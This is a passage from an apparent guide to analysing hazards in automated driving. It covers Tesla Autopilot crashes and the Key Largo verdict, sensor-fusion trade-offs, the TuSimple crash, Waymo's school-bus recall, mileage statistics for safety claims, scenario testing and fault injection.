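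Fallback behaviour is what the vehicle does, usually stop, when its software cannot continue safely. In February 2023 a Waymo car held up traffic in a San Francisco street because someone had not fully closed a back door. Another time, 20 Cruise cars lost their connection to the remote operations centre and trapped a driver among them. The Cruise accident of October 2023 showed that pulling over can be worse than staying where the vehicle is.

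For each trigger, such as a blocked camera, an open door or a lost connection, the analyst should find out where the vehicle would stop and how long staff would take to move it. A lost connection needs special attention because it can stop many cars at once and cut them off from the people who could help.

### Tesla Autopilot in Williston and Delray Beach

Driver assistance systems rely on the driver as the fallback. Two similar crashes in Florida show what happens when the design does too little to keep the driver ready. The first killed Joshua Brown near Williston, and the second happened in Delray Beach almost three years later. The NTSB describes them in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) and *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, respectively.

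| | Williston, 7 May 2016 | Delray Beach, 1 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the Tesla | 74 mph (limit 65) | 69 mph (limit 55) |
| Truck's movement | Turning left across the car's lanes | Crossing from a private driveway |
| Hands on the wheel | Detected for 25 seconds in 37 minutes of automated driving | None detected in the last 7.7 seconds |
| Collision warning or automatic braking | None | None |

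The NTSB gave nearly the same probable cause for both crashes: the truck driver failed to give way, and the car's driver was inattentive because he relied too much on the automation. It also criticised a design that let drivers disengage from driving. NHTSA found no defect after the Williston crash. The lack of braking was not unique to Tesla, as none of the manufacturers NHTSA contacted had designed automatic braking for crossing traffic.

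Tesla's manual described Autopilot as a system for limited-access highways without cross traffic, but drivers could switch it on wherever the lane markings were good enough. The road where the Delray Beach crash happened had 34 side roads and driveways in five miles. After the Williston crash, the NTSB had asked six manufacturers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and only Tesla did not officially respond.

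During the investigation of another fatal crash, in Mountain View, California, in 2018, Tesla told the NTSB that such limits do not apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where to use them. It considered Autopilot safe on undivided roads if the driver was attentive. NHTSA declined to develop a way to check that manufacturers had built in limits, preferring to act if it found a defect. Tesla was right that a Level 2 driver remains responsible, but its argument depends on the driver being attentive, and the NTSB had already found that Autopilot did not ensure this. Tesla could have imposed a limit, since its cars already used GPS and map data to identify the type of road.

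Autopilot estimated a driver's attention by measuring the small forces the driver's hands applied to the steering wheel. The NTSB considered this a poor substitute for monitoring attention, because a driver can touch the wheel while looking elsewhere. A camera that tracks the driver's head or eyes, like the one in Cadillac's 2018 Super Cruise system, is a better measure. It is still imperfect, because a driver can look at the road without taking it in.

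The timing of alerts matters as much as the sensor. At 69 mph, the Delray Beach car would have travelled more than 770 metres before showing its first warning, after about 25 seconds without hands on the wheel. A United Nations rule due in 2018 required a warning after 15 seconds. Such a warning would have alerted the Williston driver, who at one point went almost six minutes without the system detecting his hands. It would have come too late in Delray Beach, where the driver had switched on automatic steering only 9.9 seconds before the impact. A limit on where the system could operate would have left him steering for himself, and probably watching the road more closely.

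### Key Largo and the jury's 33 per cent

Eight weeks after the Delray Beach crash, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S towards a T-junction near Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot was on and would normally have limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but he was pressing the accelerator and doing 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through the junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

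The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). It did not brake or warn McGee about any of them. An analyst who checked only perception would have found little wrong. The two sides disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled automatic braking, which depends on the rules connecting detection to action. Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact, when the car was about 46 metres from the Tahoe.

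The driver monitoring also had a loophole. In three months, the system had issued McGee 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and resuming Autopilot. Tesla's records showed the pattern, but the company did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

Tesla also had a substantial case. McGee accepted that driving safely was his job and that he would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had looked up. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, argued that McGee had become complacent and confused about what the car could do. She conceded that he might have been distracted without Autopilot, and that she had no empirical data showing that the name "Autopilot" confused users. Tesla's own survey in Germany had found that only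 47 of 675 drivers (7 per cent) thought the car could drive itself, but a designer has to allow for them.

In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot. It awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company, and the trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla contends that a pre-trial agreement limits the total to $172 million, which the plaintiffs dispute (Michigan Public, 2025).

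The appeal was pending before the Eleventh Circuit in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Chamber had filed a brief urging the court to overturn the verdict, arguing in part that the verdict would oblige carmakers to adopt non-standard features. Electrek reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also backed Tesla. The Washington Legal Foundation argued in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that punitive damages made no sense when the jury had held the driver mainly responsible.

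The 33 per cent is a legal share of responsibility and does not measure how much of the crash the software caused. If McGee's lapse and the car's failure to respond were both necessary for the crash, there is no physical basis for dividing it between them. A hazard analysis should include the missing warning and the easily reset strikeouts whatever the appeal court decides.

### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

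Tesla told the NTSB that automatic braking in the Delray Beach car required the camera and radar to agree. They never agreed, partly because the vision software failed to track the truck consistently. If each sensor missed 5 per cent of real obstacles and raised a false alarm in one empty scene in 1,000, and their errors were independent, requiring agreement would cut false alarms to one empty scene in a million but raise the share of missed obstacles to 9.75 per cent.

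| Rule for braking | Obstacles missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must agree | 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Either sensor is enough | 0.05² = 0.25% | About 1 in 500 |

Requiring the radar and cameras to agree before the car brakes almost eliminates phantom braking but nearly doubles the misses. In 2016 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, described a different rule, in which radar would make the car brake for a dense object that the cameras could not identify, even a truck crossing the road. The analyst should check such statements against the rule in the installed software.

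Tesla later removed radar from its new mass-market cars and relied on cameras. Supporters point out that people drive mainly by sight and that roads are designed for it. They also argue that when sensors conflict, the software has to choose which reading to use. That choice can be wrong, as it was when Cruise's software rejected a correct lidar reading of the articulated bus. Critics reply that cameras work poorly in glare, darkness and fog, and that radar and lidar measure distance directly and fail under different conditions.

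The number of sensors does not by itself make either design safe or unsafe. For a camera-only car, the analyst should ask what would detect an object that the cameras missed. Eight cameras are not eight independent safeguards if low sun or fog affects several at once, so the company should provide miss rates for those conditions or keep the car out of them. For a car with several kinds of sensor, the analyst most needs the rule for resolving disagreements between them, along with a count of how often the software rejected the sensor that was right.

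### When the stages merge

The comparisons in the first table assume that each stage leaves a record. An end-to-end system learns to turn sensor data directly into a path or driving commands, and may not produce a list of objects or a forecast. This can remove some hazards. Uber's software, for example, lost Herzberg's history because of a rule about labels, and a network without separate labels would not need that rule. But if an end-to-end car hits a pedestrian, engineers may be unable to tell whether it failed to detect her or expected her to stop.

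Some of these systems also produce an object list for a screen or for engineers. A correct list does not prove that perception worked, because the network may not have used the list to choose the car's path. It is safer to start with what the car did, such as failing to brake, and then rerun the recording with one thing changed at a time. If the simulated car fails to stop in 40 of 100 reruns with low sun and in 2 of 100 with the sun overhead, low sun is probably a triggering condition. Engineers cannot tell from the reruns what happened inside the network, and they usually cannot repair it by editing one rule.

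Driving systems built on language models can add a written explanation, such as "slowing for a cyclist". This explanation is another output of the model and may not match what determined the path. The analyst can test it by removing the cyclist from the recording and checking whether the car still slows. In the 2025 talk on systems engineering, Cummings said that generative AI should never be in safety-critical systems. A less restrictive option is to let the model propose paths and have an independent monitor reject dangerous ones, but much of the safety case then depends on the monitor.

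Language models also serve as in-car assistants that answer drivers' questions but do not drive the car. *DriveSafe* (Kumar, Tapwal and Maple, 2026) lists 129 risks from such assistants, with one unsafe request for each. Six models refused between 19 and 58 per cent of the requests in the technical category. The test included several small or older models, and a refusal is not always the safest answer, so the figures are weak evidence about any particular car. The risk is still part of the human interface. McGee believed his Tesla would stop for a parked car, and a driver today might ask the car's assistant whether that is true. An analyst can ask the same question in several wordings and compare the answers with the owner's manual.

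## Examining maintenance: data, maps, sensors and software updates

A vehicle can be well designed at launch and become hazardous later. Ordinary servicing catches some of these hazards, such as worn brake pads, which a mechanic can measure against a minimum thickness. Inspecting the vehicle does not reveal model drift, because it results from changes in the streets rather than in the model.

At a June 2024 workshop, Cummings called AI maintenance a major and often overlooked risk, according to the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). She linked this risk to using a system outside the setting it was developed for, and gave Cruise's trouble with articulated buses in San Francisco as an example.

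That example shows a mismatch between a model and the streets, but not how quickly performance declines. The mismatch may not be drift. Cruise had tested in San Francisco for years before its robotaxi hit the bus, so the model may have handled articulated buses badly from the start.

Two Waymo recalls from 2026 are clearer examples of changing roads causing problems. NHTSA warned in one notice that the software could let a robotaxi enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed, and in the other that robotaxis might slow down but still drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. Roadworks and floods come and go too quickly for retraining to keep up. While Waymo developed permanent remedies, it restricted freeway driving for the first problem, and tightened its weather limits and updated its maps for the second.

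A company can measure drift in its own fleet. Suppose a detector missed 2 per cent of cyclists at launch. A year later, staff label 1,000 recent images of cyclists and find that it missed 35, when they would have expected 20. Chance alone would typically move the count by about

√(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.4,

so 15 extra misses are unlikely to be bad luck. If the same detector still misses only 2 per cent of the original test images, then either the streets or the cameras have changed. The two sets of images should come from similar times of day, because, as Cummings noted in IEEE Spectrum, a self-driving car can behave very differently on the same road at different hours, possibly because of the angle of the sun.

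### Five things to check

The table lists five things that can go out of date or out of adjustment.

| What to check | Hazard | Sign that it is developing | Record to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The vehicle comes too close to a kind of road user its software fails to recognise | More misses on recent recordings than on the original test set | Dates and places of data collection, audit results |
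| Maps | The vehicle follows a lane or speed limit that no longer exists | Map and sensors disagree more often at one place | Map version in each vehicle, survey dates, notices of roadworks |
| Sensor calibration | The vehicle steers or brakes for objects in the wrong position | Camera and lidar increasingly disagree about where things are | Calibration log, including checks after repairs and knocks |
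| Software versions | The vehicle runs a release with a known fault, or a combination nobody tested | Similar vehicles behave differently at the same place | Installation log for each vehicle |
| Starting and restarting | The vehicle moves on old commands or before its system is ready | Failed attempts to engage, or faults that staff clear by rebooting | Start-up logs, checklists, times of commands |

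Position errors from a miscalibrated sensor grow with distance. If a knock turns a camera by 1 degree, an object 50 metres away will appear about 0.9 metres to one side of its true position, so the system could place a cyclist in the wrong lane. Trains have a similar problem if they measure distance by counting wheel turns. If a wheel wears from 920 to 900 millimetres in diameter and nobody updates the setting, the train will overestimate the distance it has covered by about 2 per cent, or 220 metres in every 10 kilometres. Beacons on the track can correct the error, so the analyst should check how far apart they are.

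When a vehicle's map and sensors disagree, either could be wrong. The map is more likely to be wrong if many vehicles report a disagreement at the same junction, but if one vehicle reports disagreements all over the city, its sensors probably need attention.

Version records have to cover a vehicle's maps, models and sensor firmware as well as its main driving software, because each may update separately. The analyst needs the exact combination of versions in the vehicle at the time of the incident, because the company's latest release may not have reached that vehicle yet.

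### The TuSimple crash of April 2022

On 6 April 2022, a TuSimple truck was travelling at 65 mph on Interstate 10 in Tucson, Arizona, with a safety driver and an engineer on board. When they tried to switch on the automated driving system, the truck veered left across the highway and hit a concrete barrier, but nobody was hurt.

TuSimple's crash report to NHTSA, reproduced in *The TuSimple crash raises safety culture questions* (2022), confirms that the system turned the wheel. TuSimple wrote that the crew should not have tried to engage the system, because they had not initialised the computer, and that the uninitialised control unit then steered left. The report does not mention an outdated command, but an internal company report viewed by The Wall Street Journal does. According to the newspaper's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022), the internal report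 found that someone had not properly rebooted the system, which then carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old and should have been erased.

The truck therefore most likely executed an outdated command after an incomplete restart, although the official record supports only part of this explanation. At 65 mph, a truck covers about 4.4 kilometres in two and a half minutes, so the command probably related to a stretch of road far behind it.

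TuSimple blamed human error. Its chief executive, Xiaodi Hou, told financial analysts that the crew had tried to return to autonomous driving before the computer was ready. But he also called the problem a "correctable flaw" and took responsibility for it, according to FreightWaves' *TuSimple sees no change in business model in wake of safety probe*.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told The Wall Street Journal that blaming the whole accident on human error was misleading. They said the crew should not have been able to engage a malfunctioning system, and the truck should have ignored any command more than a few hundredths of a second old and should never have been able to turn so sharply at 65 mph. Koopman, one of the researchers, added in *The TuSimple crash raises safety culture questions* that people never follow procedures perfectly. He asked whether the crew had a two-person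 checklist and, if so, why they had not followed it.

The critics have the better case. The crew may well have skipped a step, but any of the three safeguards could still have prevented the crash. TuSimple's own response supports the critics' view. The company grounded the fleet, commissioned an independent review and added automated checks before the system can engage, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022).

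TuSimple (2023) announced that the federal truck safety agency had closed its investigation without penalties, and NHTSA did not open one. Neither outcome establishes what caused the crash.

TuSimple also argued that it did not have to report the crash, because the automated system had not been operating in the 30 seconds before impact. Yet Land Line's *TuSimple truck incident leads to investor lawsuit* noted that the company entered "Unknown" on the form for whether automation was engaged. A failed attempt to engage the system is hard to classify as "on" or "off", so an analyst should request records of every attempt.

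The incomplete restart is a maintenance finding, and the three missing safeguards are design findings. There may also be an oversight finding. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that safety drivers had complained that turning the steering wheel did not always switch the system off, and that managers had dismissed the complaints. A spokesman said the company sought out and reviewed employees' concerns.

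### A Waymo update and stopped school buses

Waymo's school bus problem began with a routine software update on 20 August 2025, which changed how its robotaxis predicted what other road users would do. The robotaxis already had features to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that after the update, a robotaxi stopping or waiting for a school bus with flashing red lights would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on.

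| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software |
| Mid-September | Most of the fleet is using it |
| 22 September | Waymo's monitoring picks up what proves to be the first known event |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee approves an urgent fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |

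Every affected vehicle had the fix before Waymo filed the recall, so none had to visit a workshop. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions.

NHTSA learned of the problem from a media report about a robotaxi in Atlanta. The car stopped for a school bus, then drove round the front of it, near children getting off, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The Atlanta incident also happened on 22 September, but it may not be the event that Waymo's monitoring picked up.

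Waymo pointed out that its sensors could still detect pedestrians while a robotaxi passed a bus. Such detection lowers the risk but leaves collision avoidance as the only protection for a child in the road. In one Austin incident, a robotaxi stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

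The whole fleet was fixed 56 days after the first known event, and 38 of those days passed before the committee approved the fix. Faster installation could have saved at most the remaining 18 days. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating at the usual pick-up and drop-off times, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. That measure did not depend on new software.

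### A safe update, step by step

An update should begin with an impact analysis, in which engineers list everything that uses the part they intend to change. For Waymo's August release, the list would have started with prediction and led to the features that keep the car out of the way of priority vehicles. The engineers would then need to identify when those features can make the car move, including when it has stopped for a school bus.

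The engineers then run regression tests on everything on the list. They should keep the previous pass criteria and continue each test until the manoeuvre is over. In this case, a simulated robotaxi would have to stay still until the bus had switched off its lights and folded away its stop arm.

If the software passes, the company releases it in stages, starting with a few vehicles. This limits the harm from a fault but may not reveal a rare one. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, so 12 citations in just over seven weeks works out at about 0.8 per million miles. If 5 per cent of the fleet had tried the release for a week, it would have covered about 100,000 miles, and the chance of even one citation would have been

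1 − e^(−0.08) ≈ 0.08.

For a 95 per cent chance of detecting a violation, the trial would have had to last almost nine months. Careful monitoring would detect violations sooner, because some drew no citation, but a week without a detected violation is still weak evidence of safety. The August release took about four weeks to reach most of the fleet, and the first known event came after that. Staged release therefore cannot replace tests of specific dangerous situations.

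The company monitors the vehicles during and after the release. Before the release, it should decide what to count and what number would halt it. Counting how often vehicles pass stopped school buses per 1,000 encounters would be more useful than counting passes per million miles, because most miles involve no school bus. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event, and an increase in such events led its engineers to find the cause in October.

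The last step is to prepare a rollback, so that the company can return vehicles to the previous version. Someone on duty needs the authority to order it. Engineers should check beforehand that the old software still works with the current maps, and vehicles should restart only when parked, with all old commands erased. A rollback also brings back any faults that the new version fixed. Waymo chose to write a new fix, and an analyst should ask whether it considered returning to the software it used before August.

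A fix can also create a new hazard. Waymo's November update made staying stopped for a school bus a higher priority than moving out of another vehicle's way. This is the right order in most cases, but it could leave a robotaxi blocking an ambulance. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the regression tests for the fix should include an ambulance approaching from behind.

### Violations after the fix

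The Austin school district documented 19 violations in the autumn of 2025, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six. These overlap with Waymo's 12 citations, so the figures cannot be added together. Five of the Austin violations occurred after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about the software updates. Waymo began installing the fix that day and finished on 17 November, so some of the robotaxis involved may not have had it yet. An analyst could check this in the installation log.

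Violations continued after 17 November. By January 2026 the Austin total had reached about two dozen, none involving a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). The NTSB opened its own investigation that month and later added an incident from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

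The most detailed findings so far concern 12 January, when an empty Waymo robotaxi stopped for an Austin school bus that was picking up students with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the robotaxi sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman wrote that he expected the full investigation to take 12 to 24 months and that the recall had not fully solved the problem.

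On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a remedy worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the software fix. It is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its vehicles' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

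Both statements could be true. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and the period after the fix was much longer. If there were 18 incidents in those nine weeks and 27 in the next 36 weeks of school, 60 per cent would have happened after the fix, even though the weekly rate had fallen from 2 to 0.75. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can do the real calculation without the total number of incidents and their dates. A lower rate would show that the fix had helped, but not that it was adequate.

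Waymo also said it believed the updated software handled these situations better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 12 January, five other vehicles broke the same law as the robotaxi, so the comparison may well favour Waymo. But a company can correct its whole fleet with one update, so it is reasonable to expect more of it than of an average driver.

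The original fault belongs mainly under maintenance, because an update introduced it. It also needs a testing tag, since Waymo's pre-release checks did not catch it. The January incident is mainly an oversight finding, because the robotaxi had stopped correctly and a remote assistant then gave it the wrong answer. It needs a design tag as well, because one mistaken "No" was enough to send the robotaxi past the bus's extended stop arms. An analyst should also ask whether the November update made robotaxis consult remote assistants more often, since that would create more chances for this mistake.

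## Examining testing: simulation, road miles and rare events

Waymo's tests before its August 2025 release did not reveal that the new software could drive past a stopped school bus. An analyst examining testing asks whether those tests could have revealed it. A test can reveal a hazard only if it includes the conditions that trigger the hazard, runs the part of the system that goes wrong, continues long enough for the unsafe behaviour to appear, and counts that behaviour as a failure.

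Companies combine several kinds of test because each has different gaps.

| Kind of test | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How the software handles thousands of versions of a dangerous situation, with nobody at risk | Situations the simulator's builders left out, and faults in any part the simulator bypasses |
| Closed course | How the real vehicle senses, brakes and steers in a situation that testers can repeat | Everything outside a small number of staged situations |
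| Supervised road test | Situations nobody thought to stage, with real sensors and real road users | Rare events, and what the vehicle would have done if the supervisor had not taken over |
| Monitoring in service | How often vehicles without a supervisor actually crash or break traffic law | Incidents that nobody records; it also finds hazards only after they have reached the public |

### How many miles a safety claim needs

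Suppose a company wants to show that its vehicles cause fewer than r deaths per mile. If the true rate were r, the probability of driving n miles without a death would be

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn).

The more miles the fleet completes without a death, the harder it is to believe that the rate is as high as r. To support the claim at a confidence level C, the company needs enough miles for this probability to fall to 1 − C. Solving for n gives

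n = −ln(1 − C) ÷ r.

At 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the fleet must drive about 3 ÷ r miles without a death.

In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied this to the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

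NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives the latest official estimate, 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026. At that rate, n rises to about 294 million miles, because a lower benchmark death rate takes more miles to test against. The full-year 2025 rate of 1.10 gives 272 million.

These figures are minimums because they apply only if nobody dies, and they support only the claim that the fleet is no worse than the benchmark. One death would raise the required distance from 294 million miles to about 465 million. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage needed to support stronger claims.

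| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, given no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage in the last row gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Smaller improvements take far more driving to detect. A company would need 215 billion miles to show that its fleet had 5 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers.

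Fleets are now far larger than the 100 cars in the RAND example. Waymo drove more than 90 million miles without a human driver in the first half of 2026. At that rate, covering 275 million miles would take about a year and a half, but covering 11 billion would still take more than 50 years.

### Why a software change weakens the claim

The formula treats every mile as a trial of the same vehicle. If the company changes the software, r may change too, and the earlier miles are evidence about the old version. Suppose a fleet drives 25 million miles on each release without a death. Taken alone, each release's record supports only a rate below 12 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit almost 12 times the current US rate.

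Starting again from zero after every update would be too strict, since most of the software usually stays the same. Starting from zero also ignores everything a developer does before putting a car on the road. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, a researcher describes an alternative to Kalra and Paddock's approach. This approach estimates how much safe driving should add to the confidence that developers had already justified by other means, and later versions allow for a change to the car or its use. It is more realistic, but the researcher warns that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on the initial confidence. An analyst therefore needs the evidence for that initial confidence and the impact analysis for each update since.

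### Crash rates of driverless vehicles

Injuries are common enough that driverless fleets have produced useful statistics on them. The largest comparison is Waymo's own, which covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts crashes from its mandatory reports to NHTSA, regardless of fault. Its benchmark uses police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's robotaxis drive most.

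| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, independently reached a similar conclusion. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that, in four of the same cities, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. They had 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026).

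A third comparison used insurance claims. It is only partly independent, because the reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on it. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) recounts that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers.

The reductions vary greatly by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where the benchmark predicted 404, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, where it predicted 169. Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the benchmark's. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles rear-ended them only 40 per cent less often. An analyst looking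 for remaining hazards could start with how the robotaxis brake in front of other traffic.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for every company that reports to NHTSA. This method needs no mileage figures, but it cannot show whether any company crashes less often than human drivers. The low crash rates are Waymo's, and other developers cannot use them as evidence that their own vehicles are safe.

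### Objections to the crash-rate studies

Critics can reasonably ask whether a company should assess its own safety. Waymo replies that its methods have passed peer review and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The IIHS result is a stronger answer because it came from outside the company.

The benchmark also includes drunk and tired drivers and older cars, so beating it does not show that a robotaxi is safer than a sober driver in a new car. Waymo says it is measuring its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers drive. The insurance study partly addresses the objection with a comparison against recent car models, in which the reductions were still 86 per cent for property damage and 90 per cent for bodily injury.

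Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported. Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to police and raises its benchmark to account for them, but this is a national estimate and may not fit each city. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would still be about 74 per cent, rather than 82. Waymo does not adjust the benchmark for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The cities in the study also get little snow.

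Robotaxis sometimes travel empty, so there are fewer people on board who could be injured. Waymo points out that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that there is a similar reduction in airbag deployments, which happen whether or not anyone is on board.

Deaths are the hardest part of the dispute to settle. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, called it disingenuous for Waymo to suggest that it was already saving lives. He estimated that the service, then giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average driver. That estimate is out of date because the fleet has grown, but Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. Instead, it offers simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash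 when it replaced the vehicle that started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the vehicle that had to respond. These results are encouraging, but they depend on the accuracy of Waymo's own simulator.

Waymo also pools data from all its software releases when calculating crash rates. It argues that dividing the miles by release would leave too few for reliable statistics, and that researchers group different versions of automatic emergency braking in the same way. It judges each new release through a separate safety case. These are fair reasons to use an average, but an average can hide a hazard that one release introduced. The crash rates also exclude the school bus violations reported in 2025, because those involved no collisions.

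IIHS president David Harkey said the present system of data collection "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". The researchers had to read and classify written descriptions of crashes, a method that will become impractical as fleets grow.

### Scenario-based testing

Rare events take a long time to encounter on the road, so testers create them. In scenario-based testing, they describe a situation, such as a car cutting in, and vary its details. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system, in a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's Mcity test track.

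They varied the gap and speed difference between the two cars in the cut-in, using realistic values from 11,701 recorded cut-ins. They graded each case by how hard the automated car would have to brake, compared with what human drivers had done. They left out trivial and impossible cases, concentrated on the riskiest of the rest and ran each case three times. A single collision meant the software failed that situation.

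Autoware passed 6 of 14 situations. The table shows some of the results.

| Situation | Cases | Ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% |
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Oncoming vehicle strays into the car's lane | 51 | 71% |
| Another vehicle enters a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Car makes an unprotected left turn | 91 | 3% |

The cases were deliberately difficult, so these percentages are not crash rates for ordinary driving. The first two rows still show that a developer who tested with pedestrians only at crosswalks would have seen a perfect score and missed the kind of crossing that Elaine Herzberg made in Tempe.

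A second test looked for problems that nobody had listed. The software drove about 3,500 laps among simulated traffic that behaved dangerously far more often than real traffic does. Liu and colleagues then used importance sampling to recover a realistic crash rate. This method gives each event less weight the more the simulator exaggerates its frequency. For example, if drivers in the simulator run red lights 1,000 times as often as real ones, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash.

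The estimated rate was one crash every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also exposed a fault that made the car stop permanently in a small roundabout if another vehicle edged in at a particular position. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it. In another case, the car stopped in an intersection for a vehicle that was facing a red light, because the prediction software did not account for traffic lights.

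Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true positions of all objects and bypassed its perception software, so their tests could find faults in prediction, planning and control but not in perception. Autoware is also a research platform, so the results do not show how commercial robotaxis would perform.

In tests on a real track, a Tesla with Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 avoided a dummy car or a dummy child in all ten cases. Liu and colleagues presented this as a demonstration of the method, and it can be little more because ten cases, like a small number of road miles, are too few to rule out a high failure rate. A car that failed 26 per cent of the time would still have a 5 per cent chance of passing ten similar cases in a row.

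### Fault injection

Fault injection means deliberately feeding a system errors to see whether it stays safe, as in the openpilot experiment. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues injected errors where perception software passes its results to the software that controls the car (*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Testers can then study the effect of a missed vehicle without knowing whether a dirty lens or a badly trained model caused it.

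One study simulated a car that had to cross an intersection without traffic lights while five other vehicles approached with right of way. The study ran this scenario 8,695 times with ordinary sensor error and 9,661 times with one of six added faults.

| Added fault | Odds of a collision, compared with no added fault |
|---|---|
| Misses a vehicle | 5.2 times |
| Cannot see part of the scene | 4.9 times |
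| Sees vehicles at the wrong angle | 2.5 times |
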